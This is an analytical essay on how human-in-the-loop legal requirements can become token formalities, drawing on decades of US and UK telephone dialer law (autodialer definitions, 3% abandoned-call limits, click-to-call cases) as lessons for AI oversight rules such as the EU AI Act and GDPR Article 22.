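# When human-in-the-loop requirements become formalities: what telephone dialer law shows about AI oversight

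## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is, and why telephone dialers test it

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that makes a legal result depend on a person taking part in an automated process. Data protection laws and the newer laws on artificial intelligence contain such rules, and telephone law had them earlier than most. Lawmakers generally expect the person to bring some judgment to the process, or at least slow it down, but sometimes the person does neither.

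In 2013 and 2014, the timeshare company Hilton Grand Vacations employed people to click a button labeled "Make Call" when a customer's name and mobile number appeared on their screens. A server then dialed the number. If somebody answered, the software passed the call to a salesperson, so the worker who clicked never spoke to the customer. One customer, Melanie Glasser, sued over the calls to her mobile phone. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2018), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the system was not an automatic dialer, because no call could go out until a person clicked. The federal statute that restricts automatic dialing to mobile phones therefore did not apply.

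### A duty and an exemption

Human-in-the-loop requirements come in two legal forms.

A human-in-the-loop requirement makes human participation compulsory. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which requires a telemarketer to promptly connect a consumer who answers a call from its equipment to a live sales representative. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively.

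A rule has an exemption for human involvement if it applies only to fully automatic processes, so that adding a person takes the process outside the rule. Hilton won on such an exemption. The best-known example in data law is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 applies to a bank whose software refuses loan applications unaided, but not if a loan officer takes a real part in each refusal.

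A duty to involve a human is easily confused with an exemption for involving one. Baum and Laux (2026) observe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that lawyers widely read Article 22 as demanding a human in the decision chain, which makes it sound like a duty. The two readings may have much the same effect on a firm deciding whether to hire somebody, but the difference matters when the human is only a token. If a telemarketer meets a duty by providing a live representative who cannot help, the consumer has a bad phone call, but the other rules on telemarketing still apply. If a court instead accepts an equally unhelpful person as enough for an exemption, the consumer loses everything the exempted rule would have provided.

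### Why they go wrong in different ways

A firm required to involve a person often did not want to. Staff cost money and slow things down, so the firm has a reason to supply as little human participation as the rule allows. This can lead to token performance, where a representative comes on the line late, or a reviewer has no time to read the file and no power to change the decision. The person affected can sometimes notice, as when someone answers the phone, hears silence and knows that nobody was there.

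When a rule exempts processes that involve a person, a firm can choose to add one, and it does so when that costs less than obeying the rule. In Hilton Grand Vacations' *Brief in Opposition* (2021), its lawyers told the US Supreme Court that businesses could keep using automated equipment and risk lawsuits, or switch to "more expensive, less efficient equipment" that required human intervention. Hilton switched, which its lawyers presented as compliance with a confused and overbroad reading of the statute. Three consumer groups had earlier called it evasion in the National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2019). Both briefs are advocacy, but they agree that Hilton put a person into the process because of the law. A firm in that position has no legal reason to pay for more human involvement than a court will insist on, and it will pay for only a click if that is enough.

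The same incentive exists in AI law. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, give the example of the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation for harm that the European Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues think this gave companies a reason to say that a system had a human in the loop without being more specific. They also think the vast majority of AI deployments will probably fall outside the GDPR's "solely automated" category, leaving the public with little information about what the humans in them do.

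An empty exemption is also harder for outsiders to detect. A person who receives a call cannot tell whether a worker clicked to launch it. Under the US telephone statute, Glasser had to prove that Hilton used an automatic system, and she could learn how the system worked only by suing and questioning the people who ran it.

### In, on and over the loop

Baum and Laux give a causal definition of "human in the loop", a phrase that writers on AI use loosely. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the first person a gate and the second a switch. Software that carries out its own suggestion only after somebody approves it has a human in the loop. If the software instead gives that person a short time to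 object and goes ahead unless they do, the human is on the loop.

"Human over the loop" has a less settled meaning. It usually refers to someone who decides where and within what limits a system may run but does not watch its individual decisions. Baum and Laux describe a similar category, which they call "anticipatory" and treat as one way of being on the loop.

Baum and Laux's test puts the worker who clicks "Make Call" in the loop, because there is no call without the click. They would also count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, "however routine" it is. So a person can be necessary to a process and still decide nothing. Baum and Laux accept this. They offer their categories as descriptions, and say that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use that position for oversight.

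Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which process is meant. Companies that use click-to-call systems distinguish a clicker agent, who clicks to launch each call but does not speak to the person called, from a closer agent, who receives the answered call and does speak. The clicker agent is in the loop only for launching the call, which is the part a rule about automatic dialing covers. The closer agent is in the loop only for the conversation, and a rule about having somebody ready to talk applies there. A company can therefore have people both launching calls and speaking on them, and still leave the choice of whom to call, and when, largely to software.

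### The telephone rules

The US statute in Glasser's case was the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which became law on December 20, 1991. Its main text is now in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. Except for emergency calls, it forbids calling a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system" (an autodialer) without the prior express consent of the person called. The statute defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them, and this definition does not mention people.

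The TCPA also requires consent for artificial or prerecorded voice calls to mobile phones, whatever equipment dials the number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting services in the United States and writes the detailed rules under the TCPA, still uses the word "robocall" for both these calls and autodialed ones. One of its rules requires consent to autodialed or recorded sales calls to be in writing.

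A live person can take the place of consent here as well. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit said that, under the ban on recorded voices, a telemarketer working through a list of numbers may face liability unless it obtains consumers' consent to robocalls or connects each of them with a human representative.

Companies take so much trouble over the wording because of that liability. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue without showing any financial loss. The statute sets damages at $500 for each violation, or the actual loss if that is greater, and a court may triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. Damages therefore usually range from $500 to $1,500 a call.

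These sums add up quickly. In *Meier v. Allied Interstate, LLC*, heard in the US District Court for the Southern District of California, Richard Meier complained that a debt collector had called his mobile phone about 77 times in a month while trying to reach somebody else. If every call had broken the TCPA, he could have claimed at least $38,500, and up to $115,500 if the collector had acted willfully. He lost because a clicker agent had launched each call. Class actions can involve far more calls. The National Consumer Law Center put Hilton's at 15.9 million in six months, which at $500 each would come to nearly $8 billion. Hilton would not have owed that much in practice, since some customers may have consented and some calls may have gone unanswered, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the wages of a room full of clicker agents. The law firm WSGR, which defends companies in these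 cases, cites a US Chamber of Commerce count in which TCPA lawsuits rose by more than 560 percent between 2010 and 2014.

The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, enforces its own Telemarketing Sales Rule, which exists alongside the TCPA and has separate provisions on abandoned calls and recorded messages. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, acts against silent and abandoned calls under a general power to deal with persistent misuse of telephone networks.

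Both agencies took up the subject largely because of the predictive dialer, which forecasts how many calls people will answer and dials more numbers than there are free agents. This keeps sales staff talking instead of waiting for someone to answer. When more people pick up than the software forecast, some of them find nobody on the line. Regulators count a call as abandoned if no live agent comes on within the time the rule allows.

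### A short timeline

- 1991: Congress passes the TCPA.
- 2003: The FCC describes the basic function of an autodialer as dialing "without human intervention", and the FTC adopts its limits on abandoned calls.
- 2009: FTC staff advise that soundboard calls, in which an operator answers by playing recorded clips, fall outside the FTC's restrictions on prerecorded sales calls.
- 2016: FTC staff withdraw that advice.
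- 2018: A federal appeals court sets aside the FCC's most recent reading of "autodialer", and the Florida court rules for Hilton.
- 2020: The Eleventh Circuit upholds the ruling for Hilton.
- 2021: The Supreme Court decides in *Facebook v. Duguid* that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator, as WSGR reported the next day.
- 2026: The FCC considers a request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

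### What the dialer cases offer

Most human-in-the-loop requirements for AI are recent, and courts have had little time to decide how much human involvement is enough. Telephone law has more than thirty years of rules and disputes about them. Regulators have written both duties and exemptions for the same industry, so we can see how firms responded to each.

The lawsuits also forced companies to explain under oath how they had designed their systems. Managers, software vendors and hired experts testified about what appeared on a clicker agent's screen, which server dialed the number, and what happened if no closer agent was free. Such detail is hard to get for an AI system that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims, where the public usually has only the operator's word that somebody reviews the output. The testimony should be read with care, because most of the witnesses worked for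 a company with money at stake or for one side's lawyers, and they sometimes disagreed. In Glasser's case, Hilton's expert said that agents could choose not to call a number on their screen, while the consumer groups cited testimony from the system's manufacturer that agents could not skip one.

Finally, judges had to rule on the human's part in particular systems, often on the same system more than once. The court in Meier's case listed at least seven earlier decisions about LiveVox HCI, the click-to-call software that the debt collector had used. All of them had found that the clicking was human intervention.

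## Abandoned calls: a duty to have a live person ready

Telephone law's clearest duty to involve a human is that when a telemarketer's equipment reaches a person, another person must be ready to talk. A salesperson who dials by hand meets this duty because they are already on the line. A firm that uses a predictive dialer will sometimes break it, however careful the firm is, so regulators had to decide how often a firm may fail and how to count the failures.

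### How the dialer works

Most calls in a phone campaign don't reach a person. AT&T told California's regulator that live people answered only about 20% of its predictive dialer calls, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 03-03-038* (2003). The rest rang unanswered or reached an answering machine. An agent dialing by hand would spend much of the day waiting for someone to answer, and a dialer is used to avoid that wait.

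The software continuously estimates the live-answer rate, which is the share of calls that people answer, and the number of agents who will be free in the next few seconds. It forecasts the number of free agents from how many are talking now and how long conversations usually last. It divides that number by the live-answer rate to get the number of lines to dial. If it forecasts ten free agents and people answer one call in five, it dials fifty numbers. It then monitors each line for a busy signal, an answering machine or a live voice, and transfers the live calls to agents.

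But one in five is only an average. Fifty calls might reach six people or fifteen, and if fifteen answer, five of them have nobody to talk to. The FTC explained in a 2006 notice that the dialer then either disconnects them (a "hang-up" call) or keeps them on the line in case a representative becomes free (which produces "dead air"). The California Public Utilities Commission pointed out that the person who answers cannot tell whether the cause was a dialer, a wrong number or a criminal checking for an empty house.

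Answering-machine detection also causes silent calls. A person tends to say "hello" and wait, while a machine keeps talking, so the software has to listen for a moment to guess which has answered, and during that time the person hears nothing. Trade associations told the FCC that one or two seconds was often too short for an accurate guess.

The software can mistake an answering machine for a person, which wastes a few seconds of an agent's time on a recorded greeting. It can also mistake a person for an answering machine, and then it usually hangs up silently. This second error is worse for the public, and it is harder to find afterwards because the firm's log records the call as answered by a machine, not as abandoned.

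### What a lower limit costs

A small model shows why firms resist strict limits. Suppose ten agents are free, the dialer places *n* calls at once, and each call has an independent 20% chance of reaching a live person. The number of people who answer, *X*, follows a binomial distribution with an average of 0.2*n*. The agents can take at most ten calls, so the number abandoned is *X* − 10 when *X* is above ten, and zero otherwise. The abandonment rate is the average number abandoned divided by 0.2*n*.

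| Lines dialed | Average live answers | Average agents occupied | Share of answered calls abandoned | Chance of abandoning at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 31 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 37 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 11.2% | 42% |

Dialing one line per agent abandons nobody but leaves eight of the ten agents idle. Dialing 50 lines, which matches the average number of answers to the number of agents, keeps almost nine agents busy but abandons about one answered call in nine. The largest batch that abandons less than 3% of answered calls is 37 lines, and the largest that abandons less than 1% is 31. Going from 37 lines to 31 leaves about one more of the ten agents idle.

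A 3% limit is a heavy constraint on a small team but a mild one on a big call center, because the share of calls answered varies less when a dialer calls more numbers. With a hundred free agents and the same live-answer rate, a dialer could call about 490 numbers, keep roughly 95 agents busy and still abandon only 2.7% of answered calls.

The model places one batch of calls, assumes that everyone who answers does so at the same moment, and treats every surplus call as abandoned at once. A real dialer staggers its calls, and an agent may finish a conversation just in time to take one, so fewer calls can be abandoned than the model shows. But a real dialer also has to estimate the live-answer rate, which drifts through the day, and errors in that estimate can lead to more abandoned calls. The figures therefore illustrate the trade-off between idle agents and abandoned calls, but do not predict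 how any particular system will perform.

### California's "acceptable error rate"

California passed its law, Assembly Bill 870, in 2001, before the federal agencies acted. It prohibited anyone using dialing equipment after July 1, 2002 from connecting a call unless an agent or telemarketer was free to speak to whoever answered. That provision alone would ban every abandoned call, but the next subsection required the Public Utilities Commission to set an "acceptable error rate" for connections that violated the ban.

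In June 2002 the Commission set the rate at 3% and planned to lower it to 1% the following January. It held a workshop with about 26 organizations in September, and in November it postponed the reduction to April 2003. In March 2003 it dropped the plan but left open the option of reconsidering it.

The March decision counts a call as an error if a live person answers and the dialer either cuts them off or fails to connect them to an agent within two seconds of the end of their greeting. Firms calculate the error rate each month as a share of calls answered live. The denominator matters because, if people answer 20% of calls, a limit of 3% of *all* calls would let a firm abandon 15% of the people who pick up.

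Telemarketers opposed the 1% rate mainly because of its cost. The phone company WorldCom and others presented data that they said showed employees' idle time rising by 60%. The ten-agent model also gives a rise, of about 38%, from 2.8 idle agents to 3.9, but it is too crude to show that the 60% figure was exaggerated. AT&T expected to spend $3 million to meet the 3% rate, and said that 1% would add $3 million to $4 million for just one of its telemarketing divisions. Several firms warned that call centers would move to other states and keep calling Californians under looser federal rules.

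The consumer side based its argument on the statute's purpose. The Utility Reform Network (a consumer group) and the state's Department of Justice said the legislature had meant to eliminate virtually all abandoned calls. The Department of Consumer Affairs thought the law described a "civilized" way to sell by telephone, which ruled out calling people when nobody was ready to talk to them. These groups conceded they had no data on what a 1% rate would cost the industry or how many abandoned calls it would prevent.

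That concession hurt them. The Commission found "little more than speculation" that a lower rate would significantly reduce abandoned calls, and substantial agreement that firms would leave. A firm abandoning 3% of its calls would have had to cut that number by two thirds under the lower limit, but the Commission lacked evidence of firms' actual rates. AT&T said that a 3% limit led in practice to a rate of about half that, because firms set their dialers cautiously. The interim order of 2002 had already required telemarketers to keep summary counts that could have been used to check this claim, but the decision cites none of them.

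The two sides also disagreed about what kind of rule the legislature had written. Telemarketers said that a legislature wanting to ban predictive dialers would not have asked for an error rate, which is a fair reading of the text. The consumer groups replied that the Commission was weakening a strong law. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the statute allowed for some error and the Commission chose a rate that the industry could accept.

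### The federal rules

The FTC announced its own limit on December 18, 2002, as an amendment to the Telemarketing Sales Rule. The amended rule prohibits abandoning calls and then provides a safe harbor. In a letter of March 14, 2003 to the lawyer for the Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, the FTC (2003) set out what a firm must do to qualify:

- use technology that ensures that it abandons no more than 3% of all calls answered by a person
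- let the phone ring for at least 15 seconds or four rings before disconnecting an unanswered call
- promptly play a recorded message with the seller's name and telephone number whenever no sales representative is available within two seconds of the person's completed greeting
- keep records showing that it met the other conditions.

The trade group wanted more time, and the FTC accepted in the same letter that dialers were important to telemarketing and "may inevitably result in some abandoned calls". At first it postponed only the requirements for a recorded message and the related records. Two weeks later, after reading new affidavits from call centers and dialer makers, the FTC (2003) postponed the whole rule from March 31 to October 1, 2003. It found that some telemarketers would otherwise have to break the rule or close until they could comply, and that this harm "narrowly" outweighed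 the harm of six more months of abandoned calls. Two days before the FTC postponed the whole rule, a federal court had refused to halt it on the same arguments and facts.

Congress had meanwhile told the FCC to make its rules as consistent as possible with the FTC's. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991* (2003) adopted the same 3% limit, two-second rule and ringing time requirement, and took effect on the same October date. In the same proceeding, the FCC brought predictive dialers under the TCPA's definition of an autodialer.

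The two rules differ slightly in legal form. The FTC prohibits every abandoned call but protects firms that meet its conditions, while the FCC forbids a telemarketer to abandon more than 3% of calls. The FCC also requires the recorded message to state that the call was for "telemarketing purposes", and firms must keep records that give "clear and convincing evidence" of compliance. Unlike the FTC's rule, the FCC's did not cover tax-exempt nonprofit organizations.

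The FCC had considered a limit of 5%, which much of the industry wanted and the Direct Marketing Association already recommended to its members. Several telemarketers said they already met it. The FCC was not persuaded that a 5% limit would help, because consumers were still reporting as many as 20 dropped calls a day. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the telemarketers' claims, since at a 5% abandonment rate a person would have to answer 400 telemarketing calls in a day to be dropped 20 times. Either the worst reports were very unusual, or some firms were abandoning far more calls than the industry reported, perhaps including calls that their dialers did not count.

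### Over what period?

At first, the agencies disagreed about the measuring period. The FTC required a firm to stay under 3% every day in every calling campaign. The FCC chose 30 days, accepting the industry's argument that staffing and answer rates fluctuate and that the total number of calls affects consumers more than the number on any one day.

In 2008 the FTC also changed to a 30-day period, because the daily standard "effectively precludes" the use of predictive dialers with small calling lists. One abandoned call out of 33 live answers is just over the 3% limit, so a business with a short list that reached fewer than 34 people in a day could not abandon even one call. Over 30 days the same business may reach several hundred people, and an occasional abandoned call no longer puts it in breach.

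A longer period also makes it easier for a telemarketer to abandon a large share of calls on a busy evening and lower its average with cautious dialing later in the month, which doesn't help the people it hung up on that evening.

The FCC's original rule also let firms average across campaigns, which could hide a high abandonment rate in one of them. Suppose a firm reaches 10,000 people in one campaign and abandons 1% of them, and reaches 2,000 in another and abandons 12%. Overall, it has abandoned 340 of 12,000 calls, or 2.8%, which the original rule allowed. The FCC (2012) changed this by applying the limit to each calling campaign separately, "in order to discourage intrusive calling" campaigns. If a campaign runs longer than 30 days, the firm must now calculate the rate separately for each successive 30-day period.

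### What each detail prevents

Much of the rules' length comes from anticipating ways to satisfy a 3% limit without having more people ready to talk.

The most obvious way is to hang up sooner. Sytel, a London company that sells predictive dialers, warned California that a very low limit might encourage this. A dialer can call many numbers, wait for the first live answer and drop the others while they are still ringing. Nobody has answered those calls, so none counts as abandoned. The people called hear their phones ring once or twice and stop. One industry commenter told the FCC that telemarketers often set their dialers to ring only briefly. The minimum of 15 seconds or four rings is aimed at this practice. California's regulator noticed that the FTC had such a rule, but had not examined the issue and left it for later.

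A firm might also avoid hanging up by leaving people in silence until an agent is free, but the call counts as abandoned if that wait exceeds two seconds. The two-second limit also restricts answering-machine detection. One large telemarketing firm asked the FCC to ban the technology, but the FCC allowed it as long as calls were still transferred within two seconds. However, the limit does not catch detection errors. A firm may disconnect a call that reaches a machine without counting it as abandoned, so if it relies on the software's labels, its abandonment rate will omit calls to people whom the software misclassified as machines.

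The FCC had found that when calls were silent or dropped, consumers could not ask the company to stop calling, and the agency could not pursue anyone. A recorded message tells the recipient who called and gives a number to ring. But if a recording counted as an answer, a firm could do without live agents altogether. The FCC therefore barred advertising in the message and treated a call with a recorded identification as abandoned once the firm had used up its 3% allowance for abandoned calls.

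The FCC's 2003 rule included an exception that largely undid the requirement to have a live person ready. A company could play a recorded sales message to an existing customer, and the call did not count as abandoned if the message began within two seconds. The company could therefore meet the deadline with no person available. The FTC's rule had no such exception. The FCC ended the exemption for existing customers in 2012, when it required written consent for recorded sales calls to homes.

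These provisions specify quite precisely when a person must come on the line, but not what that person must be able to do. A representative who comes on after 1.9 seconds and can only read from a script satisfies the abandonment rules as well as one who can answer questions, correct a mistake or take the customer off the list. Other rules cover some of those things, such as requests not to be called again. A regulator can measure compliance with a clock partly because the duty is only to have someone present.

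### Enforcement in the United States

Federal penalties for abandoned calls have mostly come in cases that also involved other charges. In 2007 The Broadcast Team, a Florida telemarketing company, agreed to pay $1 million to settle federal charges that it had abandoned calls by playing recordings to people who answered. The government's much larger case against Dish Network, the satellite television company, included both abandoned calls and calls to people on do-not-call lists. A federal court ordered Dish to pay $280 million in 2017. An appeals court ordered the amount reconsidered, and Dish settled for $210 million in 2020.

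Both companies had used recordings in place of representatives, so their cases do not show what would happen to a firm that had agents on duty but ran its dialer at a 4% abandonment rate. Such a firm would be hard to catch from outside, because a person who receives one abandoned call cannot work out the caller's rate over 30 days, and the figures are in the firm's own records. California's approach had the same weakness because firms did not have to submit their monthly counts, although state staff could request and sample them.

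### Britain's 3%, and its removal

Ofcom also set a 3% limit, using its power over persistent misuse under the Communications Act 2003. That power does not mention dialers, so Ofcom published a policy explaining when silent and abandoned calls would count as misuse. For several years, Ofcom told firms in this policy to keep abandoned calls to no more than 3% of live calls in any 24 hours, to let phones ring for at least 15 seconds, and to play a recorded message identifying the caller when no agent was available.

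Ofcom dealt with detection errors more directly than the American agencies did. It required a firm using answering-machine detection to include in its abandonment rate a reasoned estimate of how many people its software had mistaken for machines. This added at least some of the otherwise uncounted silent calls to the rate, although the firm made the estimate itself and had an interest in keeping it low.

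In 2010 Ofcom added a rule about repeat calls. A dialer that mistakes a person for an answering machine is likely to try the number again and may make the same mistake, so one household could get several silent calls in a day. Under the rule, if a firm's software detected an answering machine, the firm could not call that number again within 24 hours unless it guaranteed that a live operator would be available. After an ordinary abandoned call, the guarantee applied for 72 hours. The permitted failure rate for these repeat calls was in effect zero, so the firm had to have an agent ready before it dialed.

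The maximum penalty rose from £50,000 to £2 million in the same year. Ofcom fined HomeServe, which sells home repair cover, £750,000 in 2012, and the telecoms company TalkTalk the same amount in 2013. The energy supplier npower paid £60,000 in 2012. These firms had call center staff but let their dialers place more calls than the staff could answer, so their cases are closer to the problem the 3% figure was meant to address than the two American cases are.

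Ofcom then dropped the 3% threshold in a revised policy, published in December 2016 and applied from March 2017. It was concerned that some firms had taken the threshold as permission to make a certain number of silent and abandoned calls. Under the new policy, any such call could count toward misuse, and Ofcom would choose cases according to the harm caused.

### Does a number give permission?

Ofcom has good reason to worry. A predictive dialer needs a target abandonment rate, and a published limit provides one. In the ten-agent model, a firm that dials 31 lines when the law allows 37 is paying for an agent it does not use. A percentage limit also does not cap the number of people affected. A firm that reaches a million people may lawfully abandon 30,000 of them, or 60,000 if it doubles its calls.

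AT&T, however, claimed that firms stay well below the limit because they fear penalties and because each abandoned call may be a lost sale. The California regulator relied on that claim when it kept the 3% rate. AT&T was an interested party, but its claim is plausible for a firm that needs a margin because it cannot forecast its rate exactly. The claim is less reassuring for a firm that calls strangers from a cheap list, because losing one prospect hardly matters to it.

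A rule that sets no numerical limit also causes problems. If regulators enforced a ban on every abandoned call, firms would have to keep an agent waiting for each line they dialed, which would end predictive dialing. California's consumer officials might have welcomed that, but the FTC had designed its safe harbor to preserve predictive dialers. If regulators leave the ban in place and pursue only the worst cases, as Ofcom now does, they still tolerate some rate of abandoned calls, but firms have to guess what it is. That uncertainty may make careful firms more cautious, but it also lets careless firms argue that their rate was acceptable.

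The 3% limit was also useful in a way that had little to do with the exact figure, because to show compliance a firm had to define a failure, count every one and keep the count available to investigators. The better criticism of the American rules is that they let the permitted failures go unexamined. A 3% limit alone counts a hundred people abandoned once each the same as one person abandoned a hundred times. Ofcom's older policy also had a threshold, but it protected someone who had already received one bad call from getting another the next day.

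### The FCC reconsiders

The FCC may now drop its version. A draft circulated in October 2025 proposed eliminating the abandonment rules, according to the National Law Review. In the notice it released on October 29, the FCC (2025) was more tentative, asking whether to eliminate the 3% limit and the minimum ringing time. Comments were due by January 5, 2026, and replies by February 3.

The FCC's two main reasons were that predictive dialers "appear to leverage" advances in technology, including AI, and that marketers have their own incentive not to annoy people with dead air. The evidence for the first reason is thin, since the FCC supports it with a link to a dialer company's web page. Better forecasting should reduce surplus calls at any given level of staffing, but a firm could equally use it to dial more aggressively at the same abandonment rate. As for the second reason, firms had the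 same incentive in 2003, and the FCC still found the rules necessary then.

Repeal would leave the duty in place where the FTC's comparable provisions apply, but the FTC has no authority over telemarketing calls within a single state and only limited authority over telephone companies. The FCC asked whether having a rule for some callers and none for others would cause confusion, and whether repeal would relieve firms of the burden of tracking their calls. Ending the tracking would save firms work, but the records are needed to find out how often people answer a call and find no one on the line.

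The FCC had made no decision by November 2026. Its September draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), dealt with other parts of the 2025 notice and left the remaining issues pending. The final order followed on October 1. The law firm Wiley's summary, *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, lists changes to opt-out requests and fraud alerts but none to abandoned calls.

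## Dialing without human intervention: how a missing human came to define an autodialer

A telemarketer that connects every answered call to a live agent within two seconds may still break the TCPA's autodialer rule, because that rule depends on how the firm launched the call. Firms such as Hilton escaped the rule by showing that a person took part in the dialing. That defense came from a phrase the FCC used in 2003 to explain why a new kind of dialing machine did the same job as older ones, and Congress never wrote it into the statute.

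### The statutory definition

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act defines an autodialer as equipment that has the capacity both "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and "to dial such numbers". The closest the definition comes to mentioning a person is the word "automatic" in the term Congress was defining.

A random number generator makes up ten-digit numbers, and a sequential one counts through a block of them. Telemarketers used both in 1991, and the results alarmed Congress. As Judge Sandra Ikuta (2018) recounts in *Marks v. Crunch San Diego*, a machine dialing through a block of numbers would reach hospitals and emergency services. Some machines kept the line open until their recording finished, even if the person called hung up. One member of the House told colleagues about a New York mother who picked up her phone to call an ambulance for her injured child and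 found a computer call that would not disconnect.

The word "produce" fits those machines, but "store" is harder to apply because a number generator does not store anything. If the phrase about the generator applies to both verbs, a machine that can only dial from a customer list is not an autodialer. If it applies only to "produce", any machine that stores numbers and dials them may be one. Judge José Cabranes (2020), in *Duran v. La Boom Disco, Inc*, chose the second reading for the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. He thought the first made "store" redundant, since any number stored with a generator must also have been produced by it. But every mobile phone stores its owner's contacts and dials them, so judges who adopted the second reading needed another way to keep ordinary phones out of the statute. One way was to say that the phone's owner does the dialing.

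The phrase "human intervention" appears in the congressional record of 1991, where a House committee wrote that autodialers delivered the same message every time "without incurring the normal cost of human intervention". The committee was describing machines that both dialed and played a recording. The Senate committee complained mostly about the recording, which could respond only in preprogrammed ways and gave an annoyed customer no live person to hang up on. These complaints are reasons to want a person on the line to talk, but they give little reason to care whether a person launched the call.

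### From generated numbers to lists

At first the FCC kept close to the statute's wording, copying the definition into its rules almost unchanged in 1992. It also said that debt collectors were exempt from a requirement to identify themselves in recorded messages, because their calls were "not autodialer calls (i.e., dialed using a random or sequential number generator)". The FCC quoted that passage in a 2008 ruling. In 1995 it again tied the identification requirement to generated numbers. Neither the 1992 nor the 1995 order examined the definition at length, but a debt collector who read them would have concluded that dialing from a list of debtors was not autodialing.

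By 2003, lists of numbers had become far more cost effective for telemarketers than made-up ones, and predictive dialers generally worked from lists. Most industry members who commented on the question told the FCC that these machines therefore fell outside the definition of an autodialer. Consumer groups answered that the source of the number makes no difference to the person called.

The FCC sided with the consumer groups in the same order that capped abandoned calls at 3%. The statutory definition of an autodialer requires only a capacity, and the FCC found that a predictive dialer's hardware, when paired with certain software, could store or produce numbers and dial them at random, in sequence or from a database. The FCC could have rested its decision on that finding, but it added that the "basic function" of telemarketers' equipment, "the capacity to dial numbers without human intervention",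 had not changed when they moved from arbitrary numbers to lists.

The FCC worried that if using a list took a machine outside the definition, a telemarketer could evade the rules by adding a database and some software to an autodialer, and then freely call emergency lines, hospital rooms and mobile phones. Emergency lines are a weak example, since a firm has little reason to put a fire station on a list of likely customers. The argument is stronger for mobile phones, because the FCC understood that their owners paid for incoming calls, and they paid the same whether a generator or a list had supplied the number.

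The FCC's reasoning also changed how a firm could stay outside the statute. Under the 1992 order, a firm could do so by dialing from a list of numbers. After 2003 a list gave no protection, but involving a person might, because a machine that could not dial without a person seemed to lack the basic function of an autodialer. The FCC did not explain what the person would have to do, and it had no need to, because a predictive dialer launches calls by itself.

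ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, asked the FCC to reconsider. Its members called specific customers, and it argued that a predictive dialer was an autodialer only when it generated numbers. The FCC refused in January 2008 because the association had offered no new information about the machines. In a footnote, the FCC quoted its own 1992 statement about debt collectors without explaining how it fit with the refusal. The collectors still got much of what they wanted, because the FCC also ruled that a customer who gives a creditor a mobile number, for example on a credit application, has consented to autodialed calls about the debt.

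In 2012 the FCC made the absence of human intervention part of its description of the definition itself. It wrote in a footnote that an autodialer is equipment with "the specified capacity to generate numbers and dial them without human intervention", whether the numbers called are generated or come from lists. Ikuta took this to suggest that a machine could qualify even if it could not generate numbers. But the footnote refers to a capacity to generate numbers, so the FCC may have meant only that a machine with that capacity remains an autodialer when it dials from a list.

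### Present or potential capacity

The word "capacity" is also ambiguous. A dialing system may have no number generator today but gain one through a software update. The system is already an autodialer if "capacity" means potential ability, but it becomes one only after the update if "capacity" means present ability.

The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling and Order* (2015) adopted the broader meaning, under which an autodialer's capacity includes its "potential functionalities". Otherwise, a firm could evade the definition by uninstalling the feature that makes its system an autodialer, even if it could restore that feature in minutes. But the potential had to be more than theoretical, so a rotary-dial phone was not an autodialer.

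The choice of meaning also affects whether adding a person helps a firm. Suppose a call center's software waits for a worker to click before each call, but the vendor could remove that step with an update. The software may already be an autodialer on the potential reading, in which case the clicks don't protect the firm. On the present reading, they protect it until the vendor sends the update.

Smartphones made the potential reading hard to defend. An ordinary smartphone does not dial thousands of numbers by itself, but its owner can download an app that does. FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai objected to the order's breadth in his dissent, accusing his colleagues of twisting the statute's words to reach useful calls from legitimate businesses to their customers.

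### *ACA International v. FCC*

The debt collectors' association and other businesses challenged the 2015 order, and the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit decided the case, *ACA International v. FCC*, in March 2018. According to Ikuta, the court understood the order to make every smartphone an autodialer. That would turn nearly every American into a "TCPA-violator-in-waiting, if not a violator-in-fact", because one uninvited call to an acquaintance's mobile phone could break the law. The court held that the FCC's reading of "capacity" was unreasonably broad.

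The court also held that the FCC had failed to explain what an autodialer must be able to do. The FCC had indicated both that a device must be able to generate random or sequential numbers and that a device that could only dial from a stored list would qualify. The court thought either position might be permissible, but that the FCC could not hold both in the same order.

The FCC's statements about human intervention had a similar fault. It had repeatedly said that the basic function of an autodialer was to dial without human intervention. But it declined to confirm, when businesses asked, that a dialer must be able to do this to count as an autodialer. A machine that needed a person to dial might therefore still be an autodialer, even though it lacked an autodialer's basic function.

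The FCC had offered to look at each machine separately instead of setting a rule. JD Supra's *FCC Releases New Clarifications Regarding the TCPA* quotes it as declining to address the definition's "exact contours" and describing the effect of human intervention as a "case-by-case determination". This approach had some merit, since firms could have used a precise rule to work out exactly how little their workers needed to do. But a firm might not learn whether its machine counted as an autodialer until somebody sued it.

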